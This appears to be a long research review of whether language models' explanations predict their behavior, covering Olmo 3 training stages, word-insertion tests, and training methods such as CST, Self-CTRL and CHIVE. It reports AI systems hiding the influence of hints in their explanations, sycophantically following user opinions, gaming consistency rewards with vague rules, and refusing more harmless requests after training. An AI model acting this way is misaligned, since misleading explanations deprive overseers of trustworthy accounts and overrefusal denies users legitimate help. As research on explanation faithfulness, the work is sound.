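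Some measures stop working as models improve. In the test that plants a misleading hint, a model can only fail if it follows the hint. Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low failure rate may therefore mean only that a model ignores the hints. Simulation tests don't have this problem, since a change in a patient's age or symptoms should affect a good model's answers as much as a poor one's. Researchers would have to run the word-insertion test and the simulation test on the same models and questions to separate the effect of the measure from that of the task.

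## Base models, instruction tuning and preference training

Models differ in training as well as size. Instruction tuning and preference training make a base model's explanations clearer and more sensible, but Chen and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that they also make the explanations better at predicting what the model will do. Preference training rewards responses that raters approve of, and raters approve of explanations that are plausible, meaning correct and coherent. In the study, however, more plausible explanations predicted the model's answers no better than less plausible ones. Training for approval may therefore not improve how well explanations predict behavior.

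They concluded cautiously that methods such as RLHF "may not improve" counterfactual simulatability. They did not train a model to test this, so the conclusion depends on the premises of their argument.

### What raters reward

Raters usually compare whole responses rather than grade explanations separately, so a correct answer or a pleasant tone can decide the comparison regardless of the explanation. Rater approval therefore affects explanations less directly than the argument suggests.

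Preference training can also rank explanations by a standard unrelated to approval. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes DPO on pairs of chain-of-thought explanations ranked by a faithfulness metric. The model writes several explanations for each question, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones form the training pair. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for a similar aim. Chen and colleagues' doubt is about approval as the standard, and the same training methods could work quite differently with another.

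Approval is a flawed standard for explanations because the rater sees only the response. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes a model that relies on a "Math Book" when asked to solve a problem. A reward model (the model that stands in for human raters during training) cannot detect this from the response alone, so it may give a high score to an explanation that omits the book. The paper proposes adding what the explained model relied on to the reward model's input. Predictive value is just as hard to judge from a single response. A rater would have to ask the model related questions and compare the answers, which ordinary preference comparisons don't involve.

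Some evidence suggests that raters of this kind prefer the less candid explanation. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested this with questions that contained a cue, such as an argument for one of the answers. The researchers sampled each model ten times per question to find two responses with the same answer, one that admitted the cue's influence and one that didn't. GPT-4o then scored both responses on how well they followed instructions. It preferred the response without the admission in 63% of pairs from a Gemini reasoning model and 71% of pairs from a Qwen one, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference. Chua and Evans suggest that the admission itself may lower a response's score because it shows the rater that the model is biased.

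The researchers used GPT-4o as a substitute because they had no access to the reward models that the developers had used in training. The test also measures whether an explanation mentions a cue, not whether it helps a simulator. Leaving out the cue would mislead a simulator who had to predict the model's answer to the same question with the cue removed, but it might make no difference for other counterfactuals. Still, the result shows how approval and accuracy can diverge, and it goes a little further than Chen and colleagues' argument that approval does not depend on predictive value.

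### How firm is the zero correlation?

The claim that plausibility does not correlate with precision has the most data behind it. For each question, Chen and colleagues took one chain-of-thought and one post-hoc explanation from each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and people rated how plausible each explanation was. The researchers calculated the correlation between plausibility and simulation precision across the four explanations for each question, then averaged it over all questions. The average was 0.012 by Pearson's measure and 0.021 by Spearman's, which uses only rank order. Different people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.388 and 0.376. Because the raters agreed to some extent, the researchers concluded that noise in the ratings could not explain the lack of correlation with precision.

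Precision is also noisy, however. On the factual questions, each explanation came with ten counterfactuals, and simulators could make a prediction on about six of them. If an explanation's true precision is 80%, chance will typically move the figure measured from six counterfactuals about 17 points up or down. GPT-4's real precision was only 5.5 points higher than GPT-3.5's. Even if raters had always found both of GPT-4's explanations more plausible than both of GPT-3.5's, the correlation would have been only about 0.16 by a rough calculation, and disagreement among raters would have lowered it further.

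The measured values are well below 0.16, so they provide no evidence that raters favored the more precise explanations. But a difference of this size could not have produced a correlation of 0.38, so comparing 0.02 with 0.38 makes the finding look firmer than it is. In their 2023 preprint, Chen and colleagues wrote that neither noise in the plausibility ratings nor noise in precision could explain the weak correlation. In the 2024 published version, they claimed this only for noise in the plausibility ratings, and they limited the finding to explanations written by language models.

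The sample was also narrow. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both gone through preference training, so the study included no explanations from a base model and probably few that were plainly bad. The researchers did create some bad explanations for another purpose, by making a model justify answers it had rejected, and these had much lower precision. Raters would probably have found them less plausible too, because arguing for the wrong answer to a factual question usually requires a false statement or a bad inference. Including them might have made the correlation clearly positive. Approval could then be a useful signal early in training, when many explanations are bad, and stop being useful once nearly all of them seem plausible.

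### Choosing among explanations and training a model

If the true correlation between plausibility and precision were zero, choosing the most plausible of the four explanations would not improve precision on average. That would not settle how training for plausibility affects precision, because training makes the model write new explanations. These may be unlike any in the sample, and plausibility may relate to precision differently in them. More plausible explanations could even be less precise, since a model under strong pressure to please might learn to add persuasive details that have nothing to do with how it answers.

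Training also changes a model's answers. In the BLT case, GPT-4's explanation was sound reasoning, and it failed to predict the model's behavior only because of the later answer about pork belly. A rater who saw only that answer might well have marked it down, and training on such ratings could make the model's answers match its explanation without changing the explanation. Precision would then rise even though raters had never rewarded it. Chen and colleagues' correlation can't show this effect, because it compares explanations from models whose answers are already fixed.

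It takes measurements of the same model before and after each stage of training to find out which of these effects wins.

### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

Mayne and colleagues made such measurements on the published checkpoints (saved copies) of Olmo 3. The family has models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each in a Think version that writes out extended reasoning before responding and an Instruct version that doesn't. Both versions share all training up to and including the first round of SFT, which uses examples with written-out reasoning. The Instruct models then get a second round of SFT on examples without such reasoning. The table shows how the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) changed, averaged over the usual five simulators.

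| Stage | What the model trains on | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A very large body of text | Starting point |
| Midtraining and long-context training | High-quality text for particular skills, including some instructions and written-out reasoning, then long documents | Flat or lower by the end |
| SFT (shared) | Instructions and good responses, with reasoning | Rises |
| Second SFT (Instruct only) | Instructions and good responses for the Instruct model | Falls below the shared SFT checkpoint |
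| DPO | Pairs of better and worse responses, with measures to make responses shorter | Rises |
| RLVR | Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code | Rises |
| Extended RLVR (32B Think only) | More of the same | Reaches 34.3%, the highest value in its branch |

The final score of 34.3% is close to the 35.6% scored by Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size from another developer.

NSG was no higher after midtraining than after pretraining, although the midtraining text included instructions and examples of reasoning, without the special markers that later separate a user's turn from the model's. NSG rose when the developers trained the model to act as an assistant, in both model sizes and both branches.

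The exception is the second round of SFT, which lowered the score in both Instruct models, so more instruction tuning does not always raise the score, even when the examples are good responses. One possible reason is that this round teaches the model to respond without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations were also slightly less useful with reasoning switched off.

The DPO stage is the most relevant to Chen and colleagues' argument because it trains on preferences. NSG rose during this stage even though the developers were also training the model to give shorter responses, and Chua and Evans had found evidence that length penalties favor responses that don't acknowledge a cue. The rise counts against a general claim that preference training doesn't make explanations more predictive, but it is consistent with Chen and colleagues' weaker claim that such training may not help.

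The result is not a direct test of RLHF. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, whereas in RLHF the model keeps generating new responses, which gives training more opportunity to find what the reward model scores highly. The result also comes from a single model family, Olmo 3, trained with a single recipe, and Mayne and colleagues say that other families would be needed to tell whether the pattern is general. No published comparison appears to isolate RLHF and measure counterfactual simulatability before and after it.

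NSG also rose during the RLVR stage, where the reward does not depend on whether anyone approves of the explanation. The rise during DPO may therefore have had little to do with what raters like about explanations.

### What could have raised the score

The simplest possibility is that a trained assistant follows the requested format. Mayne and colleagues prompt the explained model for an explanation, a list of the most important factors, a list of other relevant information, a level of confidence and an answer. The simulator reads the explanation and the list of important factors. A base model may ramble, skip the list or drift into describing another patient, which would give its simulator less useful information. SFT would fix much of this. Format-following explains the rise during DPO and RLVR less convincingly, because by then the model has already learned to respond in the form that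 users ask for.

Tuning may make a model easier to predict by making its answers steadier. If a model answers yes to a question 60% of the time and no 40% of the time, someone who knows these odds can still expect to predict its answer correctly at most 60% of the time. If training shifts the split to 95% and 5%, that limit rises to 95%. Siegel and colleagues note that tuned models often assign probabilities much closer to 0 or 1 than base models do.

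This effect can be large. Mayne and colleagues estimate that unsteady answers limit Qwen 3 32B to an NSG of 77.8%, and Gemma 3 27B, whose answers are steadier, to 91.0%. The two models' measured scores were almost the same (35.6% and 34.9%), so Qwen's explanations achieved 46% of what was possible and Gemma's 38%. Suppose a base model had a hypothetical ceiling of 50% and its tuned version had one of 90%. If explanations achieved 38% of what was possible in both, NSG would rise from 19% to 34%, though the explanations would be no better relative to the ceiling. Repeated sampling from each Olmo checkpoint would show the real ceilings.

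Greater capability may also contribute. The smallest models in the size comparison had the least useful explanations, and a model that can't weigh a patient's symptoms sensibly may not be able to describe how it weighs them. But RLVR trains models on problems such as mathematics and code, while the test covers heart disease, incomes and employees. Any benefit would have to come through more general abilities, such as keeping track of several considerations at once.

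The last possibility, which would matter most to someone who relies on explanations, is that the model has become better at describing how it, in particular, makes decisions. Swapping in other models' explanations would help to check for this improvement. If the advantage of a checkpoint's own explanations over the substitutes grew during training, better format alone could not be the reason. Mayne and colleagues found that, among the finished models in their main study, those with a higher NSG also tended to have a larger advantage of this kind, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.66. High scores therefore seem to go with explanations that are specific to the model. But the finished models also differ in size and developer, so the same may not hold between the stages of one model's training.

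Steadier answers help a user predict a model, whatever causes them, but they don't help an auditor find out whether the model is describing its real reasons. Training could even reward a model for misstating reasons that raters would dislike, and an average over ordinary patient records might not reveal these misstatements.

### Base and tuned models in the word-insertion test

Siegel and colleagues made a much larger set of comparisons and got a less encouraging result, though on a different measure. They ran their test, which checks whether an explanation mentions an inserted word, on 34 base models and the tuned versions released by the same developers. Many developers used preference training as well as instruction tuning on their released assistants, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

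Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers showed each one ten solved examples from the data set, with human-written explanations. The model continued the pattern and explained its own answer in the same style. The researchers tested the tuned models both with and without the human explanations in the examples.

Phi-CCT is the correlation between whether a word mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it. The tuned models had a higher phi-CCT than the base models on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five possible answers, but a lower one on e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence supports or contradicts another.

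Explanation length seems to account for this. Human explanations in ECQA are longer than what tuned models write by default, while those in e-SNLI are shorter. Base models closely matched the length of the human examples, so on ECQA they wrote more than the tuned models and mentioned more of the inserted words, whether or not those words had changed the answer. On e-SNLI they wrote less and mentioned fewer of both kinds. On both datasets, the models with shorter explanations did better. Tuned models that had seen the human explanations fell in between, as expected if the examples moved their explanations towards the human length.

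Length alone can do this. Suppose researchers make 1,000 insertions, of which 100 change the model's answer and 900 don't. The model explains each answer twice, once briefly and once at length.

| | Brief explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-changing words mentioned (of 100) | 40 | 70 |
| Other words mentioned (of 900) | 90 | 360 |
| True positive rate | 40% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
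| Phi-CCT | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The long explanations mention 30 more of the inserted words that changed the answer, but also 270 more that didn't. The mention rate rises by 30 points for both kinds of word. The phi-CCT still falls by a third, because words that don't change the answer are far more common and mentioning them lowers the score more in total. Of the inserted words mentioned in the brief explanations, 31% changed the answer (40 of 130), compared with 16% in the long ones (70 of 430).

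A longer explanation can include more of the words a test looks for without adding information about the model. Qwen 2.5 72B's explanation failed because it left out "greyish". It would have passed if the model had first restated the scene, including the greyish building, and then given the same reason.

Better explanations would raise the true positive rate without raising the false positive rate. In the invented example, they would mention 70% of the words that mattered and still only 10% of the rest. When Siegel and colleagues plotted the two rates against each other, larger models showed this kind of improvement, but tuning did not clearly produce it. In the Qwen 2.5 family, a base model and its tuned version often lay at different points on the same curve.

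Tuning did give users control over where a model sits on the curve, since a tuned model can write a brief or a detailed explanation when asked. A doctor checking a single diagnosis may want to see everything that could have mattered, whereas someone reading hundreds of explanations may prefer short lists with few irrelevant words. But tuning did not make the model better at identifying which words mattered, so shorter explanations leave out more of those words and longer ones include more that didn't matter.

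### Imitated reasons

Base models do surprisingly well here, since they were imitating explanations that people had written for their own judgments, which doesn't require a model to report on itself. Imitation may work on common-sense questions because, as Siegel and colleagues point out, a competent model's real reasons are probably the ones a person would give.

This matters for Chen and colleagues' argument because, on questions of this kind, raters would approve of the accurate explanations, so rewarding plausible explanations in preference training would do no harm. Approval and accuracy would differ on questions with several reasonable ways to reach an answer. For example, a rater could have approved of either explanation of why the saleswoman would quit, but each was a good basis for predicting only the model that wrote it. Siegel and colleagues propose testing models on such tasks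 by changing the question in ways that affect one way of reaching the answer but not the other, to see whether a model reports the one it used.

### Why tuning helped in one study and not the other

The rise in the Olmo 3 models is compatible with the mixed results for the 34 pairs, because the word-insertion study removed two of the advantages that a tuned model would normally have. The ten solved examples showed base models what an answer and an explanation should look like, so format mattered less. The study also used each model's single most likely response every time, so a base model's unsteady answers did not count against it. Under these conditions, the tuned models had no consistent lead.

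Mayne and colleagues' standard prompt contains no solved examples. If they also used it for the early Olmo checkpoints, those models had to work out the format from instructions they had little training to follow. Much of the rise from base model to SFT could then reflect better formatting and more consistent answers. The two studies also differ in their questions and in what they measure, so we can't be certain that this is the full explanation. The word-insertion test doesn't credit a model for stating a rule that helps a reader with the next case, and assistants may learn to state such rules. The later rise, through DPO and RLVR, is harder to attribute to format, and more consistent answers are the most likely mundane explanation for it.

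## Training models to give explanations that predict their behavior

Ordinary post-training raised the NSG of the Olmo 3 models, although nothing in it rewarded predictive explanations. Other researchers have trained directly for explanations that predict behavior, which can be done by changing either the explanations or the behavior. In an example from Pres and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small assistant from Meta, said it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination, but then complied when a user asked for an argument that non-western thinkers should be ignored. A developer could train the model either to say it will write such arguments or to refuse to write them.

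Training can make a model's explanation match its behavior by changing either one. Changing the explanation gives an auditor an accurate description of a model that still does something objectionable. Changing the behavior improves the model, provided that the rule given in the explanation was a good one.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) presents a method, CST, that changes the explanation, in this case the reasoning the model writes before its answer. CST repeats most of the following steps for up to six rounds.

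1. The pair of questions. In one version, the original question contains a planted hint, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and the counterfactual is the same question without the hint. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking for the least of something where the original asked for the most.
2. The answers. The explained model reasons about both questions and answers them. By default, it produces one piece of reasoning per original question in the hint version and 16 in the other.
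3. The prediction. A simulator that sees the original question and answer predicts the answer to the counterfactual, once with the reasoning and once without it.
4. The rewriting. If none of the reasoning led to a correct prediction, an untrained copy of the explained model rewrites it. In the hint version, the rewrite states outright that the hint decided the answer. The copy gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
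5. The training. The explained model learns to write the reasoning that led to correct predictions and to avoid the reasoning that led to wrong ones. An example counts five times as much if the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction.

The researchers also train the model on its existing answers to some of the counterfactuals, to keep those answers stable. They don't penalize it for following hints.

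In one test question, a woman had eaten a donut that her husband was saving and wanted to know if she had done wrong. The user added that they thought the answer was no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no both before and after CST. Before CST, its reasoning noted the user's view but justified the answer on the grounds that the offense was minor. After CST, its reasoning was that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but would adjust its response to the user's perspective. The model is as sycophantic as before, but a simulator can now tell that it would have answered yes if the user had not given an opinion.

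### Planted hints and ordinary questions

With planted hints, CST raised the score of gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. The abstract calls these accuracy points, but the measure is the G-mean, which combines two rates:

G-mean = √[recall × (1 − false positive rate)]

Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator identifies as hint-driven. The false positive rate is the share of other answers that it wrongly attributes to the hint. The G-mean suits this test because a simulator that never attributed an answer to the hint would be right most of the time but score 0. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while the false positive rate stayed below 3%.

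On related questions without hints, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not all of that gain came from better reasoning. The advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the sentence questions and from 1.5 to 3 points on a set of questions about justice. On two other sets, about everyday ethics and law, a simulator that never saw the reasoning improved just as much, because the model's answers had become easier to guess. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly.

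The two headline figures use different measures, which exaggerates the contrast between them. But if a hint changes a quarter of a model's answers, raising recall from 12% to 87% adds about 19 points of accuracy, still far more than 2 points.

An experiment by Hase and Potts better explains the contrast. They moved the hint from the original question to the counterfactual, so the model had to describe how it would respond to a hint it had not yet seen. It learned to mention a hint but could only guess which one was coming. If it discussed a professor's opinion and the counterfactual contained a leaked answer key, the explanation did not help the simulator. The model faces the same difficulty with ordinary follow-up questions, which can change almost anything about the original. It avoids this difficulty when the hint is planted in the original question, because it can see the hint when it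 writes its explanation.

The method can still help when the model happens to state the right general reason. In one question, a man with a backpack looks at white objects on the ground, and the model must say whether this implies he is hiking. Before CST, it answered no because he might be on a street. The simulator therefore predicted a yes when the counterfactual put him on a mountain trail, but the model still answered no. After CST, the model explained that he could just be standing there, which also applies on a mountain, and the simulator predicted its answer correctly.

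Larger models gained more from CST. On MMLU questions with kinds of hints absent from training, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both started with a G-mean of 35%, but the smaller model reached 61% and the larger one 70%. A 30-billion-parameter model did about as well as the largest, so the benefit of size seems to level off here too, though three models are too few to establish a curve.

The gains carried over to new hints and new subjects. Training gpt-oss-20b on MMLU questions with hints raised its G-mean on medical exam questions from 25% to 72%. The gains did not carry over to hints that argue against an answer, such as a fake comment marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on four such hints. It learned the training examples perfectly, but its G-mean on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%. They also saw no transfer between the hint version of CST and the version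 with ordinary questions. This suggests that the model learns a fairly specific habit of working out its own answer and then saying whether it is deferring to someone else's.

Instructions alone helped less than training. When Hase and Potts described the test to Qwen3-235B and asked it to reason accordingly, its G-mean rose by 11 points, compared with 36 points from CST.

A model could get a higher reward by becoming more sycophantic and disclosing it. A simulator that doesn't see the reasoning rarely predicts that a hint changed the answer, so the examples given fivefold weight are mostly ones in which the model followed a hint. Each example includes the answer as well as the reasoning, so the weighting trains the model both to follow hints and to disclose that it does. Hase and Potts chose a weight of five because it left the influence of hints roughly constant in large models, and they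 warn that a higher weight can increase that influence.

### Changing the explanation or the behavior

Pres and colleagues' method, Self-CTRL, uses reinforcement learning to increase agreement between a model's descriptions of its behavior and its actual responses. The model describes in two or three sentences how it handles a category of request, such as requests involving personal information. Separately, without seeing that description, it responds to a particular request in the category. Eight judges, all the same language model with different instructions about ethics, decide whether the response complies with the description. Training rewards agreement and can adjust the descriptions, the responses or both.

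To test the result, Pres and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would refuse or comply with 400 borderline requests. The table gives Gemini's accuracy without Llama's description and the resulting NSG. The third column can be calculated from the other two.

| Training | Accuracy without description | Accuracy with description | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | about 71% | −9% |
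| Explanations | 73.2% | about 95% | 81% |
| Behavior | 78.5% | about 72% | −29% |

Before training, the descriptions slightly reduced Gemini's accuracy in predicting the model's behavior. Explanation training made them very helpful and left accuracy without them almost unchanged, as it should if behavior stays the same. Behavior training moved the model's responses towards what anyone would expect of a cautious assistant, so Gemini predicted them better without the descriptions. Accuracy with the descriptions, which had stayed vague, rose by only a point or two. The descriptions therefore reduced accuracy by more than before, which lowered the NSG.

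Behavior training reduced the share of successful attacks on HarmBench, a test of whether a model gives in to harmful requests, from 15% to 0.5%, although NSG alone would suggest that the training had failed. It also increased refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Training both sides together gave an NSG of 66% and an attack success rate of 3.5%.

In a second test, Gemini read a description and wrote new requests that the model should refuse if the description was accurate. Llama refused 36% of them before training, 92% after explanation training and 62% after behavior training. Rewarding responses that the model endorsed, without any stated rule, worked slightly better than behavior training, so little of the gain from behavior training came from the rules.

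### Accurate rules that avoid the subject

A model trained to make its explanations match its behavior can succeed by keeping the explanations vague. Early in the project, models trained with Self-CTRL drifted towards saying that they follow the principle "be safe" in every situation. Almost any response fits that principle, so it scores well for consistency but doesn't help predict what the model will do. Pres and colleagues countered this by asking for specific criteria and by using judges with opposed ethical outlooks, who should disagree about a vague rule.

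The fix did not fully remove the problem. In one case, a user asked for a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritize. After explanation training, the model's rule for requests about human control over AI was not to give instructions for hacking credit card systems, describe suicide methods or explain how to cause physical harm. It then wrote the policy. All eight judges found the response compliant, even though their instructions were to reject a rule that does not address the topic of the request.

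A reader can infer from this rule that the model refuses only extreme requests and will probably comply with a borderline one. But that is a single fact about the model, repeated under several headings, and it may account for much of the 81%. An auditor would learn little about how the model reasons about AI control in particular.

The method also needs a model that sometimes refuses. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every request in the training data, so vague and precise rules scored about the same, and explanation training barely raised NSG.

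In their other experiment, Pres and colleagues had the model describe its behavior with a number, so its answers could not be vague. They trained Llama to simulate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and then rewarded it for stating a probability of heads that matched its own simulated flips. The reward was highest on average when the stated probability was correct. For ten coins left out of this second stage of training, the R² between stated and simulated bias rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect fit. Although few real decisions can be summarized by one number, the result shows that a model can learn to report a tendency it could previously act on but not describe.

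### Finding out what drives an unexpected answer

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a system called CHIVE to collect a much wider range of behavior than planted hints and refusal rules cover. CHIVE runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out responses that seem unexpected. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses to each version and measures how often the behavior still occurs. Finally, a judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's conclusion.

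In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code that included a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared in 57%. Removing all the surrounding code made no difference. The names evidently misled the model, so the mistake was not simply a failure at arithmetic.

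Every investigation produces two kinds of training data. The first is the investigator's written account of the causes, which may be partly wrong or incomplete. The second is a set of claims, each stating that a particular edit would noticeably change how often the behavior occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the measured frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

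Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on two kinds of task separately. In the first, the model read its own earlier response and answered yes or no to a claim about it. In the second, it explained why it had behaved as it did.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Training on the yes-or-no claims also helped in new situations. Both models improved on conversations from a different source, in which an automated tool tested them in scenarios designed to expose misbehavior. They also improved on questions with planted hints, which they had not trained on at all. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same transcripts and claims to compare the models with an outsider. On new investigations, the trained models were about as good as Opus at ranking true claims above false ones.

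It is easier for a model to rank claims about its behavior well than to judge correctly whether each one is true. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes to nearly every question about whether removing a hint would change its answer. After training, when the hint was the user's opinion on a moral question, it said yes in 82% of the cases where that was correct and 9% of the cases where it wasn't. The larger model hardly ever said yes, and after training it still recognized only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer.

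These models also don't seem to draw on any special knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the claims about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. The same held with the roles reversed. The models learned how a certain model tends to respond, which another model could learn from the same examples.

The score is hard to game, because the labels come from running the edited prompts and half of the training claims are false. But someone who can run an edit has little use for a yes-or-no answer about it, whereas a written explanation could reveal a cause that nobody had thought of.

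### Writing the explanation

Training on written accounts gave weaker and more mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues used five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, to predict the truth of the claims with and without the model's explanation. The explanations of the two untrained models gave no uplift. The trained explanations helped the weak simulators and hurt the strong ones. (Karvonen and colleagues call the untrained versions "base models", meaning the models before this particular training. Both were already trained assistants.)

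The trained explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. They still improved a weak simulator's predictions somewhat. A strong simulator could already predict well from the transcript, so a wrong explanation mostly made its predictions worse.

On questions with planted hints, the larger model correctly reported whether the hint had affected its answer 68% of the time after training, up from 59%. Qwen3-8B only became more likely to cite the hint. After training, it attributed its moral judgments to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where that opinion had affected them and 82% of cases where it hadn't.

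Two differences between the tasks probably account for much of this. A model judging a claim is told which edit to consider, while a model writing an explanation has to find the cause itself, often in a long conversation with several candidates. The training signal for writing explanations is also worse, because it rewards the model for resembling a written example, whereas a yes-or-no label is either right or wrong. The example explanations cite measured results, such as the error rate after renaming a parameter. A model that imitates them on a new conversation has run no experiments, so it has to make up the results. This can't be the whole problem, however, since training on a short paragraph instead of the full report worked about equally well.

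The untrained explanations didn't help, which seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues' finding that explanations helped for all 18 models they tested. The choice of cases may explain the difference. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary decisions about patients and employees, for which a sensible account is often correct. CHIVE selects surprising behavior, and a sensible account of a surprising mistake is likely to miss its cause. Opus also predicted the effects of edits no better with any of three tools that read a model's internal activity than from the transcript alone.

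### Rewarding the right mentions

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses reinforcement learning to reward explanations directly, without a simulator. The reward is based on Siegel and colleagues' word-insertion test. It is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. This reward stands in for Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, because Phi-CCT can only be calculated over a set of explanations.

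With random single-word insertions, phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. These scores are not comparable with those of Siegel and colleagues, because this test was designed so that half of the insertions changed the answer, which raises phi-CCT.

With supervised training, both models also learned the simpler task of judging whether the insertion had changed the answer, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552. But when asked to explain their decisions, they still failed to mention the words they could identify as influential. This matches the CHIVE results, in which learning to judge causes was easier than learning to write about them.

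The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of insertion. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on phrases such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model showed any from these phrases to random words. For models trained on the phrases, the researchers report the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, after supervised training as after reinforcement learning. Such a match is unlikely, so the figures need confirmation.

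The researchers checked for two obvious ways to game the reward. A model could copy the question into its explanation, but the overlap between explanations and questions did not rise significantly. It could also say less to avoid mentioning anything irrelevant, and this did happen, mainly when the model treated the insertion as unimportant. In Hase and Potts's study, reinforcement learning without rewriting had the opposite effect, lengthening the reasoning from 137 words to 187. Their reward penalized irrelevant details only if they misled the simulator.

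### When the model changes during training

Training can also change the decisions that the model is meant to explain. Before training, the researchers in the phi-CCT study recorded which insertions affected the model's answers, and they did not update these labels. If an insertion stops changing the model's answer halfway through training, the model is still rewarded for mentioning it. The score could then rise because the model's decisions had moved back towards the old labels. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure whether this happened.

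Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested what happens to a model's explanations when its behavior changes during training. They asked Qwen3-8B whether removing part of the prompt would change its answer, and to what. That part was a hint in an exam question, the framing of a moral dilemma, or a description of the user's role in a request that the model might refuse. The correct responses for training came from the model's behavior at the start. A penalty discouraged changes in that behavior, but it still changed somewhat.

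Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, and the trained model now answers B either way. If the trained model had memorized its training, it would predict that removing the hint changes the answer to B, whereas if it were describing its own behavior, it would predict no change. On new questions where the two descriptions differed, the trained model gave the one that fit its current behavior 79% of the time for exam questions, 82% for moral dilemmas and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, the model's behavior drifted further, and its explanations fit the original model better than the trained one.

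Guo and colleagues argue that coupling depends on how well the training labels match the model's behavior at the time. When they replaced some labels with random wrong ones at every step, coupling appeared if at least 70% were correct and vanished at 60%. But when they took all the labels from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of questions, Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama or its own earlier version, although its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. Labels from a real model may do less damage than random errors because they follow a consistent pattern. Guo and colleagues also report that varying the learning rate produced evidence against their hypothesis, so the conditions for coupling are not yet clear.

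The model's explanations also tracked behavior that it acquired later. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions, without explanations, while training it to explain its answers to ordinary exam questions. The model then described how hints affected its answers to the nonsense questions with 90.5% accuracy, and with 79.8% accuracy for nonsense questions it had never seen. In another test, training on warm, empathetic replies changed how the model responded to hints, and its explanations changed too. Developers might therefore be able to run explanation training alongside their usual training without collecting new labels each time the model changes.

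Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity from one prompt into another and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. In the model trained with the penalty, copying affected both at largely the same places inside the model, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the same internal processes produce both the answer and the explanation, which would account for how an explanation can stay accurate when behavior changes.

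This seems to conflict with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that a model learned about itself no better than another model did, but the tests differ. Guo and colleagues compared how well a model describes its present and past behavior, and they trained and tested each model on a single kind of task with a single kind of cue. CHIVE covers thousands of unrelated causes, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model may need far more data on such a range before it shows any knowledge of itself. In both studies, the question names the part of the prompt to consider, so neither shows that a model can find that part unprompted, as readers usually need an explanation to do.

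## Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

Chen and colleagues expected chain-of-thought explanations to have higher simulation precision than post-hoc ones, because only reasoning written before the answer can influence it.

### Shaping one answer and predicting others

This argument conflates two claims. The first is that the answer depends on the written reasoning, so different reasoning would have led to a different answer. The second is that a reader can use the reasoning to predict how the model will answer other questions.

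Suppose a model is asked whether 391 is prime. It writes that 391 = 17 × 23 and answers no. It would have answered yes if it had missed those factors, so the answer depends entirely on the reasoning. But reading that reasoning barely helps someone predict the model's answer for 437, which is 19 × 23, because it doesn't show whether the model will find those factors too.

Conversely, an explanation that comes too late to influence a decision can still help readers predict later ones. For example, a model could reject a loan application and then explain that it rejects everyone who earns less than $30,000. If the explanation is accurate, readers can use it to predict the model's decisions on many later applications.

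A model that reasons before answering generates new reasoning for each question. GPT-4 could therefore reason differently about the pork belly question than it had about the BLT. To predict such a model's behavior, a reader has to predict both the new reasoning and the answer it leads to.

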